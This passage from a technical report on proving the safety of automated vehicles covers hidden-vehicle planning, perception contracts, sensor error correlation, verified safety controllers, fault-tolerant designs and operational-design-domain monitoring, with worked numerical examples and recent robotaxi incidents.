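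They tested this in three simulated scenes based on real German junctions. In one, the ego vehicle approached a main road at 9 m/s, and a container hid the traffic until about 2 metres before the merge. Without imaginary vehicles, the ego vehicle kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, then saw a car and braked as hard as it could, which was too late to avoid a crash if the other car was 10% over the speed limit and its driver didn't react. With imaginary vehicles, the ego vehicle slowed down early and stopped for the car. If no car had come, it would have slowed to about 2.4 m/s before it could see far enough to merge.

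In another scene, a passing car briefly blocked the ego vehicle's view of a lane. The ego vehicle slowed down more than necessary because the method kept no record that part of the lane had just been empty. Suppose the ego vehicle has seen that the nearest 50 metres of a lane with a 14 m/s speed limit are empty. One second later, a car travelling at 110% of the limit could be no closer than about 35 metres. Tracking which part of the lane must still be empty would let the ego vehicle continue sooner without weakening the guarantee.

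The guarantee covers only hidden vehicles on lanes with right of way. The sets don't include a driver who comes out of a hidden side road without giving way, or a pedestrian who steps out from behind the container. Orzechowski and colleagues also assumed that the sensors detect every unobstructed object within 50 metres.

### Slowing down before the view gets shorter

A safety layer that checks for hidden vehicles can make the ride very uncomfortable if the planner above it doesn't account for them, because the layer repeatedly triggers emergency braking when the planner calls for full speed. Nyberg and colleagues therefore built the check into the planner.

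Their planner builds a tree of possible trajectories, each of which must pass two tests. The "hope" test requires a branch to avoid the predicted motion of visible road users, assuming no hidden ones emerge. The "prepare" test requires that the vehicle could still brake to a safe stop from the end of the branch, wherever the visible and hidden road users might then be. The planner chooses the best-scoring branch that passes both. If no branch passes, the vehicle uses its stored fallback, as in the induction proof.

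Nyberg and colleagues tested three versions in a simulation of a car that approaches the crest of a hill at 14 m/s. The crest reduces the view from 50 metres to 15. With the simulated braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car can stop within 15 metres only if its speed is about 11 m/s or less.

- The version that ignored hidden vehicles stayed close to its target of 15 m/s and could not stop in time for a stationary vehicle behind the crest.
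- The version with a separate safety layer drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not anything was there. It stopped just in time when there was a vehicle. When there wasn't, it accelerated quickly until the layer intervened again.
- The new planner slowed down smoothly before the crest. It could stop for the hidden vehicle and didn't need the safety layer to intervene.

The comparison shows that a car can guarantee safety against hidden vehicles without driving jerkily. But it covers a single scene with one lane, where the hidden vehicle could only stand still or drive away from the car. A vehicle coming over the crest on the wrong side would require a much longer clear distance. Nyberg and colleagues also assume perfect perception of everything in view. They suggest relaxing this assumption by treating a strip at the edge of the visible area as hidden. That would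 help with objects at the limit of the sensors' range, but not with a pedestrian the software misses at 10 metres.

### Missed, misclassified and misjudged objects

The vehicle can miss an object entirely or detect it too late. At 14 m/s, it travels 7 metres during a half-second delay. A brief gap in detection is usually harmless if the software has been tracking the object and continues to predict its motion. The dangerous case is an object the software hasn't detected at all by the time the vehicle is too close to stop.

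If the software mislabels an object, it applies the wrong behavioural assumptions. For example, if it classifies a person sitting on the kerb as street furniture, it treats them as permanently stationary. It may then verify a plan that passes half a metre from them, although a person accelerating at 2 m/s² covers a metre in the first second.

If the ego vehicle misjudges the lead car's speed, it calculates the wrong safe following distance. In the RSS example with both cars at 25 m/s, the safe gap was 58 metres. If the lead car is actually travelling at 22 m/s, it can stop in a shorter distance, so the ego vehicle needs a gap of 67 metres. In the worst case that the formula covers, an ego vehicle that keeps the 58-metre gap hits the lead car at about 8 m/s.

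Software can also detect objects that aren't there. A false detection can't make a vehicle following a verified plan hit anything, but it can make the vehicle brake suddenly in front of a tailgating driver. Lowering the detection threshold therefore reduces the risk of missing a real object but increases the risk of being hit from behind.

### Errors that sensors share

Automated vehicles often combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Cameras need light, lidar pulses scatter in fog and spray, and radar waves pass through fog but give only a coarse outline of an object. Because these weaknesses differ, a developer may hope that at least one of the three sensors will always detect a pedestrian.

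Suppose each of three sensors misses one pedestrian in a thousand. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same pedestrian once in a billion encounters. But suppose 1% of encounters happen in very bad weather, when each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians, and each misses only 0.05% the rest of the time. Each sensor still misses about one in a thousand on average, but all three miss the same pedestrian about once in 800,000 encounters. That is over a thousand times as often, even though their errors are independent within each kind of weather.

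Other causes can be worse. Sensors on the same roof have nearly the same view, so a bus can hide a cyclist from all of them. One program usually combines their data, and an error in that program affects everything the vehicle perceives. If engineers trained the networks for all three on recordings without wheelchair users, all three networks may handle wheelchair users badly.

Suppose the vehicle has 100 encounters an hour in which it must detect someone to avoid a collision, and one miss in a thousand is fatal. If perception's share of the overall target is one fatal collision per 6 × 10⁹ hours, the vehicle can miss at most one person in 600 million. Three sensors that failed independently would meet this limit. With the shared bad weather, the vehicle would cause a death about every eight million hours. That is better than the human rate of roughly one per million hours that Shalev-Shwartz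 and colleagues use, but about 750 times the rate allowed for perception.

Nobody can label enough images to measure a miss rate of one in 600 million directly, so the claim depends on evidence that the sensors fail independently, which is easier to test. In a million encounters, a camera that misses one pedestrian in a thousand misses about 1,000. Engineers can check how many of those the lidar missed too. If the errors are independent, the lidar should have missed about one of them. If it missed 50, the sensors share a weakness. Engineers have to repeat the test in each kind of weather and light, and for different kinds of road user.

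A perception test needs an independent record of who was present, such as footage from roadside cameras or the known positions of test dummies. A record made from the vehicle's own sensors will leave out anyone whom all the sensors missed. Engineers also need to count the misses that affect safety, because a detector could find 99.9% of all objects, most of them parked cars, and still miss people who are about to cross the road.

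### Perception contracts

The safe amount of measurement error depends on how the controller uses the measurement. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its controller starts braking when the measured distance falls to 30 metres. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 26.25 metres to stop, so the measurement can be up to 3.75 metres too long. At 10 m/s the car needs only 13.3 metres, so the measurement can be up to about 16.7 metres too long. A measurement that is too short only makes the car brake early.

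Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign turned this idea into a general method. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) defines a perception contract as a formal description of the errors perception can make while the whole system stays safe. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares it to a guarantee that a speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 mph, so a driver who always keeps the reading at least 5 mph below the limit never speeds.

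The method starts from a proof that the controller is safe when perception is perfect. The proof supplies an invariant *I*, a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves. Let *x* be the true state and *z* the estimate that perception supplies. The controller responds to *z* with the action *g(z)*, which takes the vehicle to the state *f(x, g(z))*. The contract *M(x)* is a set of permitted estimates for each true state, and two conditions have to hold:

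1. f(x, g(z)) ∈ I  for every x ∈ I and every z ∈ M(x)
2. h(x, e) ∈ M(x)  for every x ∈ I and every e ∈ E

Condition 1 means the vehicle stays safe whichever permitted estimate it acts on. Condition 2 means the real perception system *h* produces only permitted estimates in all the conditions *E* that the contract covers, such as light and weather.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues calculated the permitted errors for a simulated electric car that kept to its lane on straight roads. The neural network LaneNet estimated the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. They divided the possible positions and angles into small cells and fitted a linear formula to the network's typical estimates in each cell, including any consistent bias. They then used an optimisation program to find the estimate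 nearest to the formula's value that would make the controller break the invariant, and set the permitted error just below that distance. A program-checking tool verified condition 1 for the controller's actual code.

In some cells, more than 90% of the network's estimates were within the permitted error. Near the lane centre, few were, because the invariant required the car's deviation never to increase, and even a tiny error could increase it slightly. These failures are harmless, and Astorga and colleagues removed most of them by allowing small deviations to grow. They also used decision trees to describe more complicated sets of permitted errors. With the relaxed invariant and a constant speed of 2.8 m/s (10 km/h), every training image in 30 of 40 regions led to a safe action. The other 10 included regions where the car was near the edge of the lane and pointing away from the centre.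 There, the network often failed and the controller steered the car off the road.

So the proof shows that a slow, simulated car stays in its lane as long as its network's errors stay within the contract. It doesn't cover other road users. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends the method to a landing aircraft and a drone that flies through gates. The extended method can also identify conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) use a related contract to find the range of conditions in which a vision-based landing system remains stable. Similar results for road vehicles could help a developer decide where to set the ODD's boundary.

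### Why the contract holds only with some probability

A computer can prove condition 1 because the controller and the vehicle's motion have mathematical descriptions. Engineers can only test whether the network meets condition 2 because, as Astorga and colleagues explain, nobody has a formal specification of which images correspond to which true situation.

Astorga and colleagues ran 800 simulated 20-second drives to test how well their contracts applied to new images. In the 30 regions where all the training images had been safe, the contracts correctly separated safe estimates from unsafe ones about 99.9% of the time. In the other regions, the figure was 80% or 89%, depending on how they described the errors. These percentages measure the accuracy of the contracts, not how often the network was right.

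Even the share of estimates that comply with a contract isn't a probability of safety. Hsieh and colleagues sampled positions, angles and lighting uniformly, and they warn that their result would apply to real driving only if we knew how real conditions compare with the sample. For example, a network might comply in 99% of images overall but in only 60% of those with a low sun, which a car driving west every evening would often face.

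Miao and colleagues used the contract in reverse while the simulated car was driving. A second neural network calculated a set of states the car might really be in from each estimate, and the controller acted on the most dangerous of them. If the true state is always in the set, the car provably stays safe. This correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe, and those runs took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

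That is a large improvement, but a drive contains thousands of estimates, so at 91.2% compliance the proof's condition would almost certainly fail at some point during any trip. Most such failures are probably harmless. Nine of the 12 unsafe runs used the same steering method, and none used the method that tolerated errors best, so changing the controller may be as useful as improving the network. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2024) appropriately claims only that the calculated set contains the true value "with high probability".

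### What ISO 21448 requires for unknown hazards

A camera that works exactly as designed can still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults, doesn't cover this because nothing has broken. The relevant standard is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These include gaps in the specification, such as having no rule for what the car should do about a mattress on the motorway, and limits on performance, such as the camera's trouble with the sun. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, but not cybersecurity.

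The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Known hazardous scenarios are easier to address because engineers can reproduce them and change the design. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises what the developer must do. The developer first identifies hazards and sets a limit on the remaining risk, then looks for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a weakness leads to dangerous behaviour. Before release, the developer must show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is also within the limit. Recommended methods include exploring real roads for new scenarios and testing a fleet over a long period. After release, the developer must monitor the vehicles and check whether the original risk estimate was right.

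The standard therefore requires a developer to estimate how much danger remains in the hazards nobody has found, but not to find every hazard, which would be impossible. In one of its examples, automatic emergency braking may react to nonexistent obstacles no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, a rate the developer can calculate from traffic statistics. Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the road testing that such comparisons need. Every method they examined had substantial shortcomings, and none could replace road testing completely.

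Engineers can speed up part of the search by deliberately adding errors. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a method that injects weaknesses into the perception system to expose unknown hazardous scenarios. For example, a simulation could delete a pedestrian from the vehicle's list of objects for half a second and check whether the vehicle still stops. Such tests can identify which errors are dangerous, but engineers still have to measure how often those errors happen on the road.

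The limits on error may also need to differ between scenarios. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested driving models that turn camera images into actions and found that a single limit on sensor noise was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios. It proposes a separate limit for each scenario and a limit on how often severe errors occur. This would let the vehicle operate in more conditions, but only if it can recognise which scenario it is in.

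To handle scenarios that nobody anticipated, the vehicle needs a detector for unfamiliar sensor data, because a neural network can give a confident answer to an image unlike any in its training data. Engineers can test the detector by leaving whole categories out of its training, such as horse riders or overturned lorries, and then measuring how many it flags while the vehicle still has time to slow down. They also have to count false alarms, because operators will soon switch off the detector or raise its threshold if the vehicle slows down for every unusual advertisement. Good results on the omitted categories are only indirect evidence that the detector will flag things nobody thought to test.

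## Whether software and hardware deliver the plan in time

The induction proof for the stored plan is about an algorithm, and it assumes that the program implements that algorithm correctly, that the computer finishes on time and that the car follows the trajectory. Any of these assumptions can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a programmer typing a plus instead of a minus, the processor being busy when an answer is due, or a brake valve sticking.

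### A safety controller with a machine-checked proof

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) shows how much can be proved about a simple driving function that keeps to its lane and stops for whatever is ahead. Differential dynamic logic is a language for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The researchers checked their proofs with KeYmaera X, a program that others have used for RSS.

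The design divides the driving between two controllers. The nominal controller requests an acceleration, and it may be any program, including a neural network, as long as its requests stay within fixed limits. The safety controller passes on safe requests and otherwise brakes as hard as possible. A separate module supplies a critical position, such as the rear of a stationary car, which the ego vehicle must not reach while moving.

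Let *D* be the distance to the critical position, *v* the speed, *T* the longest time between two decisions, *a* the greatest acceleration that the nominal controller may request and *b* the car's full braking. In the simplest of the five designs, the safety controller accepts a request only if:

D ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b

This allows for the worst case, in which the car accelerates as hard as permitted until the next decision and then brakes. At 25 m/s, with *T* = 0.1 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 8 m/s², the car needs 42.2 metres to stop.

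The proof depends on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true in every cycle. Here the invariant is *D ≥ v²/2b*, which means that the car can still stop in time. The researchers found it by hand, then proved that it holds at the start, that each round of deciding and driving preserves it, and that it implies the safety requirement. Because *T*, *a* and *b* remain symbols, one proof covers every combination of their values.

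A more permissive design uses the requested acceleration instead of the greatest possible one. The obvious formula for this design takes into account only where the car is at the end of the cycle, and the verification exposed this as an error. Suppose the car moves at 1 m/s, the nominal controller requests braking at 2 m/s² and the cycle lasts one second. The car stops after half a second, having travelled 0.25 metres. In the formula, however, it reverses for the other half-second, so the required distance is only 0.06 metres. The safety controller would accept the request with an obstacle 0.1 metres ahead, and the car would touch it. With a cycle of a tenth of a second, the error is less than a centimetre, but a tester who looked only at the end of each cycle would never find it.

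Selvaraj and colleagues turned the assumptions of the proof into requirements for the rest of the car. The nominal controller must respect its limits, and the vehicle must follow the acceleration request exactly. The model assumes the car can't roll backwards, so the ODD has to exclude roads steep and slippery enough for that to happen. The hardest requirement is that the critical position must never be closer than the car's braking distance. A child who runs out 6 metres ahead violates it, and so does a stationary lorry that the sensors detect too late. The proof therefore doesn't resolve the difficulties with perception and other road users, and it leaves out steering, delays and disturbances.

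### Proofs that pass a faulty controller

KeYmaera X can confirm that a conclusion follows from a model, but an error in the model can make a bad controller look safe. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) examines two such errors.

One modelling error is to let the surroundings adapt to the controller. Suppose the model picks a new obstacle position in every cycle and assumes that the car can always stop before reaching it. As the car accelerates, this assumption forces the obstacle further away, so a controller that never brakes never hits anything. A second error is to assume so much that the controller has nothing left to do. For example, if the model allows the car only to brake, every controller passes.

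The paper proves that certain conditions on the loop invariant rule out both errors. In the first example, an invariant requiring that the car can still stop for the obstacle's old position exposes the controller that never brakes. This check is useful to an auditor because a developer could present a proof without noticing that it proves nothing. It doesn't catch a false assumption, such as a braking figure that the tyres can't achieve.

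### From the model to the code

Even a sound model may differ from the program that runs in the car. Selvaraj's doctoral thesis, *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (2022), describes checks on software that manages automated lane changes. One requirement was that the car always move to the side it has indicated. The researchers translated the code by hand into two formal models. Two tools that explore every state of such a model each found a violation of this requirement. Reviews and simulation confirmed that the code contained a real bug.

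Translating code into a model by hand can introduce errors or leave out the line that contains a bug. The team therefore tried two algorithms that learn a model automatically from the code. One failed, and the other succeeded after the team simplified the software's inputs and outputs.

Engineers can also prove properties of the code directly. SPARK, a programming language with its own proof tools, automatically checks for errors such as division by zero. But the lane-change requirement was much harder to state in SPARK, because it concerns the whole function and SPARK needs conditions on individual pieces of code. Selvaraj suggests linking SPARK to differential dynamic logic, so that a proof could extend from the design to the program, but leaves this to future work.

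In *Challenges and remedies for developing safe automated driving functions* (Nenchev, 2024), a BMW engineer writes that formal verification in industry is often limited to simple controllers for following a vehicle, keeping a lane or changing lanes. Developers can also generate controllers automatically from formal requirements, but they have mostly used them to limit or monitor other controllers.

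### A checker around an untrusted planner

Nobody can yet verify a planner with millions of learned parameters in this way, so developers put a smaller program around it. In the simplex architecture, an untrusted controller drives until a checker finds its next action unsafe, then a simpler backup controller takes over. Selvaraj and colleagues use a version of this design, as do Pek and Althoff, whose backup is the stored plan.

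*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tested the architecture on one-tenth-scale model racing cars. The checker computes everywhere the car could go if it keeps its current command for a short time. If this region overlaps a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the backup takes over. The original controller must propose safe actions for 1.5 seconds before it gets control back, which prevents rapid switching.

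The collision rates in the table are averages over twelve simulated settings, which differed in speed, number of opponents and whether the track had obstacles.

| Controller | Runs with a collision, no checker | Runs with a collision, with checker |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 57% | 0% |
| Neural network that steers from camera images | 68% | 20% |
| Steers towards gaps between obstacles | 10% | 17% |

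The checker clearly helped the neural network, although it used no information about how the network worked. The remaining collisions are unsurprising, because Musau and colleagues had not verified the backup controller. They also assumed that opponents would hold their speed and direction, and they didn't test whether the backup could still avoid a crash after taking over. They eliminated all collisions in later runs by making the checker look much further ahead, but the backup then drove far more of the time.

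The gap-following controller got worse because of one combination of speed and opponents, where it had no collisions without the checker but collided in every run with it. All the rates are multiples of 20%, so there were probably only five runs per setting, but five collisions in five runs are hard to attribute to chance. One possible explanation is that the backup never drove faster than 0.3 m/s and so became an obstacle for the other cars.

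On a road, the main danger of an unnecessary intervention is a rear-end collision. Suppose the safety controller brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s, and a driver 30 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, reacts after 1.5 seconds and also brakes at 8 m/s². That driver covers 37.5 metres before braking and hits the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle had braked at 4 m/s², the same driver, still braking at 8 m/s², would have stopped in time. Selvaraj and colleagues proved that their safety controller may use any braking between what the situation requires and the car's maximum, so it needn't always brake fully. A developer should therefore report how often and how hard the safety controller intervenes, as well as how many collisions it prevents.

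### Learned planners on public roads

Vehicles with learned planners already carry passengers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that proposes trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, criticises competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands. He argues that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but a separate check can catch errors that the planner can't.

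Unlike the safety controller that Selvaraj and colleagues verified, Waymo's layer is "AI-based" (Waymo, 2026). The company says the layer compares every proposed trajectory with physical constraints and traffic laws, and that it draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. A learned checker may recognise dangers that no simple formula covers, but developers can't prove it correct as they can a rule about braking distance, so the evidence for it has to be mostly statistical.

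An end-to-end system is harder to check. If the network outputs only a steering command, the checker has to work out where that command leads, as the one on the racing cars did. It also needs the positions of other road users, which the network may never calculate explicitly. The developer then has to supply them from a second perception system. This costs more, but the second system may detect a pedestrian that the first one misses. If planner and checker share one list of detected objects and a pedestrian is missing from it, the planner may steer towards the pedestrian and the checker will approve.

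### An answer before the deadline

The proof for the lane-keeping function assumes that the computer makes each new decision within *T* seconds of the last. If a decision comes late, the car can crash even though the controller's code is correct. Suppose that the software uses *T* = 0.1 seconds and accepts a request at 25 m/s, 42.2 metres from a stationary obstacle, but the next decision comes after 0.5 seconds. If the car accelerates in the meantime, it then has 29 metres left but needs 42 to stop, and it hits the obstacle at 14 m/s (51 km/h).

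A guarantee needs an upper limit on how long the calculation can take. Musau and colleagues could not derive one, because their cars ran ordinary Linux and a widely used robotics framework, neither of which guarantees when a task will run. They instead measured how long checks took on the car's own computer. With a budget of 10 milliseconds, checks averaged 5 to 6 milliseconds, but 0.6% to 1.6% ran over, or roughly 400 to 1,200 an hour at 20 checks a second. Many of these probably still finished within the 50-millisecond control cycle.

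In one of the two settings, no check exceeded a budget of 25 milliseconds. Thirty one-minute runs contain about 36,000 checks. Even if overruns were independent, the result would show with 95% confidence only that they occur less than once in 12,000 checks, or once in ten minutes of driving. Safety-critical systems normally use a real-time operating system, which can give the checker priority over other tasks, and engineers analyse the program to find its longest possible running time.

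The workload also varies with traffic. Gruber and Althoff point out that a busy junction may contain more than 100 road users, many of them pedestrians and cyclists. Their anytime method reduces computation in two ways. It starts by assuming only that each road user stays below a top speed, so the area each could reach is a disc that grows with time. It adds limits on acceleration and lane changes only if the disc overlaps the planned trajectory. It also reuses the areas from the previous cycle and computes only the last time step afresh. The reused areas remain valid because new measurements can only rule out possible movements.

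On a laptop processor, checking a left turn with three other road users took 12 milliseconds, about an eighth of the time the full calculation took. At that rate, 100 road users would take 0.4 seconds, or four time steps, unless the computer split the work among several processor cores. If another driver breaks an assumption, which is when the time savings matter most, the old areas may be too small, and the software has to calculate that driver's areas again from the beginning.

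If the computer is late with a new plan, the vehicle can use the stored plan only if some component detects the missed deadline and sends the stored plan to the brakes and steering. If the stored plan is in the computer's memory, a crash can make it unavailable along with the computer. A sensible design keeps the stored plan and the deadline timer on a separate controller with its own power supply.

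### Keeping control after a fault

ISO 26262 addresses faults in electronics and software. It gives each hazard an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how well the driver could act to avoid the harm. Without a driver, the last factor cannot lower the level. Higher levels require more rigorous design, review and testing.

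The standard's usual target for random hardware faults at level D is less than one violation of a safety goal in 10⁸ hours. If hardware and software together may cause at most one fatal collision in 6 × 10⁹ hours, a car that only just meets this target is safe enough only if at most one violation in 60 causes a fatal collision. For software, the standard prescribes how to develop it but sets no target failure rate, so compliance is evidence of careful work but gives little information about how many bugs remain.

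In an ordinary car, an assistance system that detects a fault can switch off and leave the driving to the driver. A driverless vehicle has no driver to take over, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning that after a fault it can still steer and brake well enough to reach a safe state. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues at the chip maker NXP and Eindhoven University of Technology, 2020) describes a design with a main driving channel and a simpler backup that has its own sensors and network. After a fault, the vehicle enters one of four degraded modes.

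| Mode | Typical cause | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | Fault in the backup channel | Drives to a repair shop |
| Comfort stop | Fault in the main driving functions | Pulls over gently, using the backup |
| Safe stop | Fault in the main controller or network | Cuts power to the main controller, then pulls over quickly or stops in its lane |
| Emergency stop | Faults in both channels | Brakes as hard as it can without using sensors |

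Fu and colleagues note that finding a safe place to stop could take several minutes, so the vehicle has to be ready for a second fault during that time. They also trace a sequence of three faults. A sensor fails, and the program that monitors it fails before it can report the problem. A second monitor detects this and shuts down the affected software, and the backup begins a comfort stop. If the backup's controller then fails, the main controller makes an emergency stop.

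The team modelled this logic and used a program to check five requirements in every reachable state. The final model had more than a billion such states. An early version could deadlock because the backup filled the network with messages about a faulty sensor, which stopped the main controller from sending the command to begin the detour. The program took more than ten days to find this, and it had found nothing wrong when the modelled network could hold only one or two waiting messages instead of three. Road tests would have been very unlikely to produce that exact sequence of events.

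However, the model assumes that the vehicle detects every fault, that the power supply and backup network never fail, and that some degraded mode remains after any combination of faults that occurs. Fault detection matters a great deal. Suppose that each channel fails independently once in 10,000 hours. If the vehicle notices the first failure at once and stops within three minutes, the other channel also fails before it stops about once in a billion hours. If faults in the backup go unnoticed for 100 hours, the vehicle loses both channels about once in a million hours. The rate is about the same if one fault in 100 disables both channels together, for example through a shared power cable. Engineers can test detection by deliberately causing faults, but only faults they have thought of.

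The model also treats the vehicle as safe as soon as it begins a safe stop or an emergency stop, but braking at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s takes three seconds and 39 metres. If the vehicle went straight over that distance in a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it would drift 1.5 metres sideways, enough to put part of it in the next lane.

### Staying on the planned trajectory

Even a car with no faults strays from its planned trajectory because of wind, bumps and brake delays. The Munich method allows for this by checking an enlarged area around the ego vehicle, but this leaves less room in the lane. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres free on each side. If it may stray by up to 0.3 metres, the planner can use only 0.5 metres of that.

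Engineers can estimate how far the car may stray by driving many manoeuvres and recording the largest deviation, but a patch of ice may produce a larger one. Assuming a larger deviation is safer but makes the vehicle drive more cautiously. When Musau and colleagues allowed the parameters of their car model to vary by 20%, the median area the car might cover grew fivefold, and the neural network's share of the driving fell from 80% to 63%. When they allowed 45% variation and the car also estimated its own position, the network drove less than 2% of the time.

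Partial brake faults are harder to cover this way. If one brake circuit fails and full braking drops from 8 to 4 m/s², a car at 25 m/s needs 78 metres to stop instead of 39, and no reasonable allowance for tracking error covers the difference. The developer can base every plan on the braking that remains after any single fault. In the RSS example with a lead car that brakes at 8 m/s², the safe gap then grows from 16 to 58 metres. Otherwise, the developer must show that a brake fault will hardly ever coincide with an emergency, which requires the vehicle to detect the fault before it needs the brakes.

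## Staying inside the design domain and finding a safe place to stop

A car that has lost a brake circuit should stop driving soon, and so should a car with no faults that encounters conditions outside its ODD. The sixth premise is that the vehicle detects the problem in time and has somewhere safe to stop.

### Attributes and situations

ISO 34503, the international standard of 2023 for specifying an ODD, gives developers a classified list of attributes of a vehicle's surroundings. Shakeri objects to calling this a list of ODD attributes. In his terms it describes the operational domain, which is everything a vehicle could meet on the road, whereas an ODD is the part that one particular system can handle. If the first attribute can take any value in the set *D₁*, the second any value in *D₂*, and so on, the operational domain is every combination of values:

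OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The ODD consists of the combinations that make every statement in its specification true.

Suppose the operational domain's only attributes are the road type, with three possible values, and whether a pedestrian is present. Of the six combinations, a specification that requires a motorway without pedestrians allows only one. That combination still covers an enormous number of situations, because there may be a mattress in the lane, a lorry shedding gravel, or somebody driving the wrong way. The attributes describe the setting, whereas a situation also includes where everyone is, how fast they are moving and what they do next. A developer can add an attribute for objects on the road, but this covers only the mattress and not the wrong-way driver. When Shakeri wrote, there was no known method for generating scenario descriptions from the attributes of the operational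 domain.

An auditor can check whether a specification covers every attribute on the standard's list, but not whether the developer has considered every situation the specification allows.

Specifications also omit some attributes, and under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an omitted attribute can take any value. If a specification doesn't mention power cuts, for example, junctions with dark traffic lights are inside the ODD and the claim of a safe plan covers them. Under the opposite rule, the vehicle would be outside its ODD most of the time, because something unlisted is usually happening. The permissive assumption is also fairer to outsiders, because a developer can't excuse a crash by pointing to a condition the specification never mentioned.

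### A smaller domain

A narrower ODD leaves fewer situations in *R*, the set that the vehicle can reach, so the developer has less to show. For example, San Francisco restricted robotaxis during Fleet Week, a naval festival that draws crowds to the waterfront. According to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*, the city closed much of the northern waterfront to them from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, but still allowed taxis, Uber and Lyft.

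With that restriction, nobody has to show that a robotaxi always has a safe plan among the festival crowds. But a passenger who wants to see the ships has to walk the last part of the way or take a different taxi. The method also works only for events scheduled in advance, so the city can't use it for an unexpected power cut.

### Detecting an exit

Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as checking whether the vehicle's current surroundings, as measured by its sensors, satisfy the statements in the ODD specification, so a car without a smoke detector can't check a statement about smoke. Shakeri leaves two practical problems to later work: how to allow for measurement errors, and what to do when a statement is false only briefly. Reacting to every brief violation would make the vehicle stop unnecessarily, while waiting to confirm each one would let it keep driving outside its ODD.

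A monitor that checks only the car's current surroundings will also detect some exits from the ODD too late. Suppose the ODD excludes dense fog, and a car travelling at 25 m/s detects a fog bank 60 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the car needs 91 metres to stop, so it enters the fog at about 16 m/s. The monitor therefore has to check that the road ahead meets the ODD specification for at least the car's stopping distance.

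Nightfall, the edge of the map and forecast snow give hours of warning, but a power cut can switch off a whole district's traffic lights in an instant. Floodwater is visible, but its depth often isn't. According to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026), Waymo recalled its software and temporarily suspended services after one of its cars encountered a flooded road in San Antonio.

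Police can change the rules of a road without changing any condition in a typical ODD specification. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes California Highway Patrol officers slowing traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared. A driverless Waymo tried to get past the patrol cars until officers steered into its path, then stayed behind them. A monitor that checked only the road type, weather and speed limit would have found nothing wrong.

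Roadworks cause similar trouble. GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) reports that seven Waymos drove between the cones into closed lanes on Bay Area freeways in May 2026. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece by a climate campaigner, adds that three Waymos later drove into another closure, on U.S. 101, and that the state's DMV then barred the company from every freeway in California. The monitoring failed if the ODD excluded closed lanes, and perception or planning failed if it included them. The specification has to state whether closed lanes are in the ODD, because otherwise the engineers responsible for each part can assume that someone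 else has handled them.

A vehicle can leave its design domain suddenly, so the claim that it always has a safe plan must also cover the time between the exit and a safe stop. The developer can extend the claim by adding every situation in that period to *R*, which requires the stored plan to work in the conditions after the exit. For example, if a cloudburst could cut the available braking from 4 to 2 m/s², a car at 25 m/s would need 156 metres to stop instead of 78, and its stored plan must allow for the longer distance before the rain starts.

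### Is a stopped vehicle safe?

The induction for stored plans assumes that nobody runs into a stationary car. Some drivers do, so the risk depends on where the vehicle stops and how long it stays there.

The simplest minimal risk condition is a stop in the lane. It requires little more than working brakes, and from 25 m/s it takes about six seconds at 4 m/s². But if the lane carries 1,420 cars an hour and the vehicle stands there for ten minutes, about 240 drivers have to notice it. If one driver in 100,000 fails to notice and hits it, and one in ten of those crashes is fatal, each stop has about a one in 4,200 chance of killing somebody. To keep deaths caused by these stops below one per 6 × 10⁹ hours, the vehicle could make such a stop only once every 1.4 million hours.

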